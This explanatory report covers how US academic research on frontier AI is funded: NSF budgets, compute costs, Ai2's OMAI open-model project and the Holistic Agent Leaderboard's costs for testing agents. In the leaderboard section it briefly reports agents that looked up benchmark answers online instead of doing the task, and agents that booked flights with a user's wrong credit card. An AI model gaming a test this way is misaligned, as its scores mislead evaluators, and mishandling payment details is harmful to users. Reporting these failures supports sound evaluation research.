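# Funding for academic research on frontier AI systems in the United States

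## How university research on AI is paid for and what studying a frontier model requires

University research on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States depends on outside money, most of it from the federal government. The largest federal source for computer science is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in nearly every field outside medicine. Another is the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories and many of the largest public supercomputers. Companies, foundations and state governments add smaller sums. For decades this funding was enough to keep academics at the front of AI, and many of the field's main ideas came from university laboratories.

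University research funding no longer pays for the largest AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and Stanford researchers wrote in late 2024 that no university could build one to match industry's, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities together 5, universities alone 1, and other organizations 2, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The research group Epoch AI picks the models for this list by hand, based on record results, historical importance or heavy citation. The list can therefore miss useful university models that few people cite, but the gap between companies and universities is still large.

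Whether outside scientists can afford to study the systems that AI companies build depends partly on how they study them. "Outside" here means that the developer neither employs the scientists nor controls their work. Building a model is one way to learn about it, but the other ways cost far less.

### Four kinds of study

A researcher can train a model, test one through a company's paid interface, examine the internals of one that anyone can download, or observe how people use one. These approaches differ in cost mostly because they need different amounts of compute, or processing power.

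Training a large language model is the expensive kind of research. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of a large downloadable model from 2024, therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each graphics processor (GPU) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs close to $9 million, excluding staff, failed runs and data. The largest company models cost even more to train.

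Few academics have anything like that hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The run described above would take about 125 years on four GPUs.

Some questions nevertheless require training. The clean way to find out whether a particular batch of data causes a particular behavior is to train the model twice, once with the batch and once without. Scientists can do this with small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. Small models are also closer to large ones in quality than their size might suggest. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer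 parameters. A small model that does well on benchmarks is a good one to study, though it still differs from the model the company sells.

Testing a model through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a company's model without seeing its internals, takes very little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. A test of 1,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each, on the same 70-billion-parameter model, therefore takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than one twenty-millionth of the number used to train it. The company runs the model on its own machines and charges the researcher a fee that grows with the length of the task. Tests of AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps per problem, can therefore strain a grant where a question-and-answer test would not.

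The harder limits on this kind of study come from the company's control of the model. The company sets the price and terms of use, and it can change or withdraw the model halfway through a project, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Researchers can see what the model writes but have to guess at what produced it. Outsiders increasingly have to accept these conditions. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 through an API, the most common form of release, and withheld the training code for 80. Without that code, outsiders have trouble reproducing results or checking a developer's safety claims.

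Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, allow a third kind of study. A researcher can record the numbers passing through the model as it answers, alter some of them, and see how the answer changes. APIs don't normally allow this. The developer has already paid for the training, so the researcher mainly needs enough GPU memory to hold the whole model at once. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. The typical academic with four GPUs can manage that. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight models now, takes up two terabytes and needs 25 such GPUs just to load. A laboratory may therefore have enough hardware to study a mid-sized model this way, but not the open-weight models most like those at the frontier. Researchers can also only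 infer whether their results apply to closed models.

Studying how people use an AI system takes very little compute. A sociologist might give half of a group of students access to a chatbot and compare their work with the other half's, or ask volunteers to share their past conversations. The money goes to staff and participants, and an ethics board has to approve the plan. The obstacle is getting data, because the fullest record of how people use a frontier model is in its developer's logs, which outsiders can see only if the developer agrees.

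Only the first of these activities can require frontier-scale compute, and only when the researcher wants to produce a frontier-scale model.

### From the president's request to a student's stipend

Several government bodies must act before anyone can spend federal research money. The president first sends Congress a request for each agency. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), for example, is dated 3 April 2026 and covers the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Congress does not have to follow the request. For fiscal year 2026, the president asked for $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

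Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that lets the agency spend a stated sum. It funds NSF through six accounts, the largest of which is for research and related activities. Congress often finishes after the fiscal year has begun, and until it does, a temporary law called a continuing resolution usually keeps agencies at the previous year's level. The president did not sign the law settling fiscal year 2025 funding until March 2025, more than five months after that year had begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

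NSF divides the research account among its directorates, and each publishes calls for proposals. The main call for computing is *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), known as Future CoRe. It offers up to $280 million a year for 400 to 600 awards across eleven programs, from the theory of algorithms to robotics. A typical project gets $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. No project may receive more than $1 million in total, and NSF discourages budgets above $300,000 in any one year. Universities and nonprofit research organizations may apply, but companies are not listed as eligible. No researcher may take part in more than two proposals in twelve months.

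Larger awards are rare. In a 2024 call, now archived, NSF expected to make four to six computing awards of $3 million to $5 million each. Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications, reports in *NSF's Biggest Computing Award Now Comes With a Kill Switch* (2026) that the largest award now available, Expeditions in Computing, offers two to four teams up to $15 million each over seven years, or just over $2 million a year per team.

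Anyone searching for these funding calls now has to try both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order applies to new documents and doesn't change existing statutes and grants. The legal definition also stays the same for now, so a federal "SI" program covers what an AI program covered. The label is unrelated to the older use of "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that agencies have mostly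 complied, though both terms still appear on their websites. For example, the link for finding "funding in SI" on NSF's *Super Intelligence* page runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

NSF sends proposals to outside experts for written reviews. A panel usually discusses the competing proposals, and an NSF program officer recommends which to fund. In fiscal year 2025, NSF collected 197,242 reviews of 43,532 proposals, between four and five for each, and funded roughly one proposal in five. *NSF in June 2026* (Griffin, 2026), an article on the same company's blog, reports that NSF has since lowered the minimum number of reviewers per proposal from three to two. NSF is also testing ways to save unconventional proposals that a panel seeking consensus would drop. Allen and Taufer point out that no federal payment covers the weeks that faculty spend on losing proposals, so a university with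 a staff of proposal writers has an advantage over one where professors write proposals by themselves between classes.

The agency awards the money for a stated project to the institution, which is legally responsible for it. NSF commits the full amount of a standard grant at the outset but pays a continuing grant in installments, if later appropriations allow. The university takes part of the money for indirect costs, its overhead for buildings, administration and shared services. Most of the rest usually goes to doctoral students' stipends and tuition, a month or two of the professor's summer salary and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher. Equipment, API fees and cloud services have to come out of what is left. A professor who spent a year's funding of $250,000 entirely on GPUs at $2 an hour would get 125,000 GPU-hours, less than 3% of the total for the training run worked out above.

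NSF aims to decide on proposals within about six months, and a typical project runs for three or four years, so a team that names a particular frontier model in its proposal will probably see several successors before it publishes. Delays cause further problems because laboratories hire students and order equipment around the expected date of an award. AAU, an association of research universities, reports that some campuses have received no award despite high reviewer scores, that others have waited for renewals that have not come, and that payments arrive late because agencies have lost the staff who handled them. In its August 2026 calls for proposals, NSF encouraged both requests for up to five years of support and greater use of its short, rapid grants, which seem better suited to a subject that changes every few months.

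### Awards and allocations

Researchers can also get computing without buying it, through an allocation of time on shared computers. An allocation may cover the GPU-hours for a study, but it includes no money to pay a student. That money comes from a funding award, which may leave nothing for GPUs. A project that needs both an allocation and an award usually has to win two separate competitions, and winning one does not entitle it to the other.

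NSF allocates much of this time through a program called ACCESS, which sorts requests by size. A first project can get a small allocation quickly, while large requests go through competitive review. Allen and Taufer report that the program has served more than 2,000 institutions, but they also found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the top class for research activity) made up about 71% of users of such national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a newer NSF-led program, supplies computing, data and models on the same principle.

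Free computing from the government may also affect researchers' independence. Brandi Geurkink, director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need protection from governmental interests as much as from corporate ones, and that public computing programs should have corresponding safeguards. She did not argue for refusing government support, and 85% of respondents to her coalition's survey named lack of funding as a top barrier.

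### What computing departments spend

The best figures on academic computing budgets come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of departments that grant doctorates (a few respondents are whole schools or colleges). It covers externally funded research spending across all of computing, not AI alone. Among 57 US departments that reported every year from 2020, median spending rose from $8.6 million in 2024 to $10.0 million in 2025. The 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million over the same period, while the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed almost flat, between $2 million and $5 million. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

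A few very large projects could account for most of the jump at the top, because only five or six of the 57 departments in the group lie above the 90th percentile. Across all 93 US departments that answered in 2025, the 90th percentile was lower, at $36.8 million. Arizona State University's computing school was near that level, reporting nearly $39 million for fiscal year 2025 in ASU News' *From lab to real life* (2026).

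The spread among those 93 follows the size and type of the institution:

| Departments | Number | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US | 93 | $3.6M | $9.2M | $36.8M |
| R1 universities | 79 | $4.7M | $11.4M | $41.9M |
| R2 universities (the next class for research activity) | 11 | $1.9M | $3.4M | $7.9M |
| 1–25 tenure-track faculty | 25 | $2.2M | $3.3M | $6.2M |
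| 26–50 | 43 | $6.9M | $10.8M | $27.0M |
| 51–75 | 18 | $13.1M | $20.6M | $49.4M |

A department with 26 to 50 professors and the median budget for its size spends roughly $220,000 to $420,000 per professor on research each year, or one to two typical NSF awards. Spending also varies by state. Allen and Taufer compared 146 R1 universities and found that median computing research spending was $6.1 million in the states that NSF gives extra help because they have historically won little of its money, and $14.9 million elsewhere.

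Alphabet, Google's parent, plans up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported in October 2026 in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree". That is about 4,500 times the research spending of a department at the 90th percentile. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Alphabet is buying data centers and chips that will last for years and also serve its search engine and cloud customers, while a department spends largely on people's time over twelve months. A researcher can also test Google's model without spending as much as Google did to build it.

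The cost of a particular study is a fairer comparison for a department's budget. The 70-billion-parameter training run would cost about $9 million in GPU time, nearly as much as the median department spends on all its research in a year. One ordinary NSF award would pay for a professor to ask the same model 1,000 questions many times over.

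## Training models in order to study them: university hardware and the NSF–NVIDIA open-model project

A university group with a few GPUs can train a language model from scratch if the model is small by commercial standards. To find out how small, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed academics about their hardware and then timed well-known models on it (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). Allen and Taufer's figures on academic GPUs and cloud budgets match the survey's results.

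### What university hardware could train in 2024

The Brown University team circulated the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries answered, and about 60% of them were doctoral students. The sample was small and self-selected, so it gives only a rough idea of conditions at American universities, and the data are now more than two years old. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then NVIDIA's newest data-center GPUs, and that share has presumably risen.

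Respondents were short of both GPUs and time on them. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped ones could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer around deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the university's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits a model to what fits on a single machine. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

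Renting would avoid the queue, but it costs more over time. A machine with eight A100s, the previous generation of data-center GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Most respondents used their GPUs to run existing models, train small ones or fine-tune, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns by predicting text, and only 17% reported doing it for language or vision models of under a billion parameters.

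Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long this hardware would take to train existing models. They chose models whose developers had published enough of the training recipe to copy it, timed a few steps on one to eight GPUs, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the whole run. The results are projections because the full runs were not completed.

The main example is Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023 for research on how models learn. EleutherAI trained it on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100 GPUs would take 41 days (164 GPU-days) with ordinary software and 18 days (72 GPU-days) with tuned software. Tuning therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction in GPU-days.

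Some of the tuning speeds up the arithmetic. The software compiles the model into instructions that suit the chip, uses handwritten code for the slowest layers, and drops the last few digits in certain multiplications. Other techniques save memory. The GPUs can divide the model's working data among themselves instead of each holding a full copy, move some of it to the computer's main memory, or throw away intermediate results and recompute them later. These steps take time, but the freed memory lets each GPU process more text at once, which often more than makes up for the delay. The best combination differs from model to model, and on average it ran 2.3 times as fast as the median combination. The team excluded any technique that changes the training recipe, so following this advice should produce essentially the same model.

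Eighteen days may be optimistic, and a real run could take a month. Assuming about six operations per parameter per token, finishing in that time would require each A100 to run at more than 90% of its rated speed, and well-run training jobs usually reach around 50%.

The projected time in days rises steeply with the size of the model. Prices are for buying the whole machine in 2024:

| Pythia model | 4 A100s ($85,000) | 8 A100s ($160,000) | 4 H100s ($130,000) | 8 H100s ($250,000) |
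|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 69 | 32 |

The typical respondent, with four GPUs for days at a time, could train the smallest of these models and perhaps the next smallest. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take almost six months on four A100s.

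The paper's title refers to two ways of training Pythia-1B. Four H100s, in a machine costing about $130,000, would take 8 days, while two RTX 3090 gaming cards, in a machine costing about $4,000, would take 108. Spreading the machine's price over five years of use, as Khandelwal and colleagues do, gives a cost per run of about $600 on the H100s and, by the same method, about $240 on the gaming cards, excluding electricity. The cheaper machine is still hard to use for research, because comparing two versions of a model takes two runs, or seven months.

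### The distance to the frontier

Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹), or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a round number that people often use for frontier models, is about 55,000 times larger. Four A100s, which can train Pythia-1B in 18 days, would need about 2,700 years for the larger run at the same rate. Eight H100s, the fastest machine in the table, would need about 600 years. Even these figures are optimistic, because a model trained at that scale would probably not fit in the hardware's memory.

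Many frontier models take less computing than that. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, says this count includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them. A run of 10²⁵ operations would still take the four A100s about 270 years.

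At the speed and price assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each GPU, and $2 per GPU-hour), a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and training Pythia-1B costs about $2,500. Companies negotiate their own prices and newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true cost of a large run could easily be half or double these estimates.

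The final run is only part of the cost of training a model. *Open by design* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit behind the OLMo models, estimates that the exploratory work before that run makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If the same share held for a final run costing $140 million, the whole effort would cost nearly $800 million. The largest Expeditions in Computing award, at $15 million, would pay for about one run of 10²⁵ operations, with almost nothing left for the people running it.

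### One institute trains the models and gives them away

NSF can pay one organization to train large models and publish everything, though it cannot afford to have every university do so. In August 2025 it announced such a project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI ("multimodal" models handle images or video as well as text). NSF is contributing $75 million, and the chipmaker NVIDIA is adding $77 million. Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in Seattle in 2014, leads the project. In its announcement, NSF acknowledged that university laboratories and federally funded researchers could no longer afford to create and study powerful models.

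The funding lasts five years, according to GeekWire, which described the package as funding and infrastructure, so some of it probably comes as equipment. NSF's share comes from a program for projects too large for an ordinary grant but too small to count as a national facility. Ai2 (2025) named Noah Smith, one of its research directors and a professor at the University of Washington, as principal investigator. The University of Washington, the University of New Hampshire, the University of New Mexico and the University of Hawaii at Hilo also share the funding.

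OMAI is large for an NSF computing project but small by the AI industry's standards. If Ai2 spent the entire $152 million on GPU time at $2 an hour, it would get about 10²⁶ operations, enough for a single large training run, with nothing left for salaries or failed runs. Ai2 therefore has to train smaller models and make them more useful to scientists than one would expect from their size. NSF is also putting a lot of money into one project. Its share averages $15 million a year, which would support 75 ordinary awards of $200,000 a year.

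Studying AI is only one of the project's aims. NSF's announcement gives more space to models that help scientists in other fields process literature, write code and make discoveries. The first applications include new materials and protein function. The announcement also lists work on the core weaknesses of language models.

In May 2026 Ai2 started using a computing cluster built for the project. The cluster runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips at a site outside Austin, GeekWire reported, and the company Cirrascale manages it. Ai2 has promised to share the models, data and methods it produces on the cluster with other scientists. Scientists who want to run their own experiments can apply for GPU time on shared federal computers.

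The project's first models came out before the cluster was running. Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's web page, lists OLMo 3, a family of language models released in November 2025. A later version, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, is the model that Stanford HAI compared with Grok 4. Molmo 2, which works with images and video, followed in December. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks, according to Ai2. OLMo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a new design, came out in March 2026. In some cases it needs only about half as much training data to match earlier models.

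In October 2026, Ai2 released OLMo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On 30 November it released Olmicro, a set of five small language models for studying how models learn. The next day it released a 4-billion-parameter research agent, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as trained entirely in simulated search environments.

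### What full openness adds to open weights

Along with a model's weights, which are the end result of training, Ai2 publishes the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Scientists can use these to investigate how the model came to be the way it is.

Training data can help researchers explain a model's behavior. Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, and colleagues studied why language models treat logically equivalent facts differently, and traced the difference to how often the people or things involved appear in the training text. Yuan He told Ai2 that OLMo "uniquely enabled" this work because it is fully open source. With only the weights, the team could have documented the difference but would have had to guess at the cause. Researchers can also check whether a test's questions were in the model's training data, in which case a high score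 may mostly reflect memorization.

Checkpoints make some training experiments much faster. If a researcher suspects that something in the last tenth of Pythia-1B's training data caused an unwanted behavior, they can load a checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through, finish the training without the suspect data, and compare the result with the published model. This takes about 1.8 days on four A100s, compared with 18 for a full run, so the typical academic in the 2024 survey could do it. This method works only for changes late in training, and it needs the original code and data as well as the checkpoint.

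Olmicro extends this approach to several sizes of model. Its five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and share one design and training recipe, so a researcher can check whether an effect grows or fades as models get larger. Ai2 built the set because language models have changed a lot since Pythia came out in 2023. Few laboratories could have made it themselves, since training a Pythia model about as big as the largest Olmicro model would take 71 days on four A100s.

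Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behavior, gaps in medical knowledge and copying of human-written text. It is hard to tell how far these results apply to Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough about how they train those models.

### Trouble at the institute

Within a year of winning the award, Ai2 lost many of the people who built its models. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on AI at a scale that Ai2 could not pay for. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep up. Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, as did Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead both OLMo and OMAI. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff there, including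 the core of the OLMo team.

Hajishirzi kept her professorship at the University of Washington, and in April the OMAI page still listed her as the university's co-principal investigator, though the page may have been out of date. If she still held that role, an employee of a company building frontier models was helping to lead a project meant to give scientists an alternative to such models. Smith remained in charge, and Ai2 said the departures would not affect its commitments to NSF and NVIDIA. In an interview with Ai2 (2026), Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, listed understanding how models behave among the institute's priorities.

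Ai2's other funding is changing too. Paul Allen left instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and is now the institute's main source of support. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the foundation is replacing its general annual support with funding for specific proposals, and will probably favor practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation said it was still developing its broader strategies. Companies are also funding applied work. In November 2026, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop a climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). If these trends continue, Ai2's work on open language models will depend more heavily on OMAI, and therefore on NSF and NVIDIA.

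Ai2 has kept releasing models since the departures, but the language models it announced at the end of November and the start of December are small. OLMo-core 3 suggests that Ai2 intends to train larger ones.

### Do academics need to train at the frontier?

Universities can't train frontier models, but this may not matter much, because scientists can learn a great deal about AI without training them. Controlled experiments on modest models have corrected mistakes about famous ones. When OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, did unusually well in 2021, researchers attributed most of its success to its training objective. More careful experiments later showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues say this correction took three years, and argue that the field would explore more ideas if smaller groups didn't assume they couldn't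 afford such experiments.

Companies also commonly train a series of small models and extrapolate from the results before committing to a large run. If exploratory work takes up most of a training effort, a university that studies small models is doing a version of much of the work companies do.

The Brown team's tuning cut the cost of training older models to about a third on average, and OLMo Hybrid's design should save more. Such savings do less to help universities catch up with companies than they might seem to, because companies can use published improvements too and keep many of their own secret. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to models' recent gains in ability. If so, a university with enough GPUs for a 10²⁵-operation run still could not reproduce a Claude model trained with that many operations, because it wouldn't know Anthropic's unpublished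 methods. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers need it to discover better algorithms.

Open-weight models from companies remove another reason for laboratories to train their own, since many can afford to fine-tune or examine an existing model. But these models don't come with everything that Ai2 provides, and a company can stop releasing them at any time.

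Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers for a report published in April 2023, and many named talent before compute when asked what limited their work. This suggests that more GPUs would not solve every problem. But the respondents must have answered before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and researchers tend to choose projects that suit their equipment. Someone who gave up on training large models years ago may not feel short of compute. In the Brown survey, two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's computing at three out of five or lower, though they were not asked to weigh GPUs against salaries or colleagues.

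It is also hard to keep talented people without enough compute. Ai2 had talented staff, but it lost its chief executive partly because it couldn't offer him enough compute. A university that spent all its money on hiring might lose people for the same reason.

The main argument for training at scale is that some behavior appears only in large models. In the best-known paper making this case, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues identified tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. Versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations, for example, could do hardly any three-digit addition. Anyone who studied only those versions would have had little reason to expect the larger ones to manage it.

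Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). At 80% per digit, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, but its score seems to jump. A researcher who counted correct digits could have predicted the improvement from small models.

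The models these studies call "large" also used less compute than today's frontier models. At the prices used above, 2 × 10²² operations cost about $28,000, which an ordinary NSF award could cover. A well-funded laboratory can now study much of what seemed to require an enormous model in 2022.

Scoring doesn't explain everything, though. If a small model can't finish a day's programming work, researchers can't use it to find out whether it would cheat along the way, no matter how they score its partial successes. Studying such behavior requires a model that can do the work, but researchers don't necessarily have to train one. They can observe the behavior through an API or in a large open-weight model.

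Researchers need to train a model themselves when they want to know which part of the training caused a behavior. A clean comparison requires two complete runs, which at 10²⁶ operations each would cost about $280 million in total, nearly twice the OMAI budget. Repeating only the last 1% of such a run would cost about $1.4 million. Universities could raise that much for an important question, but the company that trained the model would have to hand over a late checkpoint, the code and the data.

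## Testing AI agents independently: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Testing an AI agent costs more than asking a finished model 1,000 questions, which is very cheap. An agent is a language model working inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it take actions such as opening web pages, editing files or running code. The scaffold contains the instructions, tools and rules for when to stop, and the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

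To evaluate an agent, researchers give it a task and an environment to work in, let it act until it finishes or runs out of time or money, and then check the result. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, usually a few dozen to several hundred. In one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets open-source software with a reported bug and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

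### Why agents cost more to test

Most of the extra cost comes from the number of steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold normally sends it the whole record of the task each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the fiftieth. The total over 50 steps is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. A task with 100 steps takes 10.1 million, about four times as many.

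*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices of $15 per million tokens read for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, reading alone would cost about $38 for the 50-step task on Opus and 26 cents on Gemini. Reading a 2,000-token question would cost three cents on Opus. Real bills can be lower because companies heavily discount text that the model has recently processed.

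Grading can cost money too. Software can check whether a bug fix passes its tests, but open-ended work needs a judge. In *PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so they used a language model instead, at about $66 a paper. A stronger model would have cost $830 and was barely more accurate.

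Agents also need testing more than once, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, April 2026), a survey of evaluation costs by the EvalEval Coalition, which works on methods for evaluating AI, includes an example in which success on a customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 60% chance of success, only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸) would pass that test. The agent must have been dependable on some tasks and much less so on others, and testers can't tell which from a single attempt at each.

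### What the Princeton team built and found

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by a team at Princeton University, offers an unusually detailed public account of what testing AI agents costs. Kapoor and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They first wrote software that can run many agents on any of nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take someone a week. The software uses hundreds of rented machines at once, so tests that would have taken weeks finish in hours, and it records every request to a model and its price.

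The team then made 21,730 runs, each an attempt by one agent at one task, using nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, among the best available in 2025, as well as much cheaper ones. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but the findings about cost and method are still useful.

Spending more often bought nothing. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper option did at least as well as the most expensive one. The team also compared lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes out its thinking before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. (The paper's abstract describes this as lower accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result, because the 21 include ties.)

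Agents with similar scores could differ greatly in cost. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold scored 40% and cost $1,577, nine times as much as GPT-5 in another scaffold, which scored 42% and cost $171. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so there is no good evidence that either agent was better.

The team searched the logs with software that uses language models and found problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's card details. The logs also showed that a scaffold supplied with one of the benchmarks contained actual examples from the test, so the team had to leave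 those runs out of its analysis after paying for them.

Some providers also made testing harder by changing the model behind a name without notice, and an OpenAI update broke several scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project combined.

Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, supported the work, as did two Princeton AI programs. OpenAI gave credits for testing its models. The paper's acknowledgments list no federal funding.

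By April 2026 HAL had grown to 26,597 runs, and the team had stopped adding new models. HAL's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, confirms the pause, and Hugging Face attributes it to a shift to studying reliability. The team may also have been short of money, but neither source gives that as a reason. According to the website, Claude Opus 4.5's results improved so much after the team moved it to a different scaffold and corrected some grading errors that the team declared one of the nine benchmarks solved. That improvement suggests why the team had doubts about its scores.

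### The price of a careful comparison

HAL's evaluations cost $40,000, or $1.84 a run. In most cases that paid for only one attempt at each task, which is not enough to measure reliability. Running all 81 combinations of model and benchmark eight times would cost about $320,000.

PaperBench costs more per agent. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 at March 2025 prices, so 20 papers cost $8,000, and grading adds $1,320. Hugging Face puts the total at about $9,500. At that rate, testing six models three times each would cost $171,000. Starace and colleagues ran a comparison of that size, but their bill was probably lower because most of their models were cheaper than o1.

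The PaperBench comparison would cost most or all of what a typical NSF computing award provides in a year, leaving little or nothing to pay students. The repeated HAL comparison would cost more than the yearly budget that NSF encourages projects to stay within. HAL as the team actually ran it would have cost about a fifth of a $200,000 yearly budget, which is a lot for one experiment but possible.

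Whether it is worth paying to run each task eight times depends on how much the agent's results vary between runs. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, an agent that solves about half of them in a single run gets a score with a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, running each task eight times reduces the error to 2.5 points. If it solves the same 25 tasks every time, repeats don't reduce the error at all, and the evaluator would do better to spend the money on more tasks.

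### AutoformBench and the cost of failure

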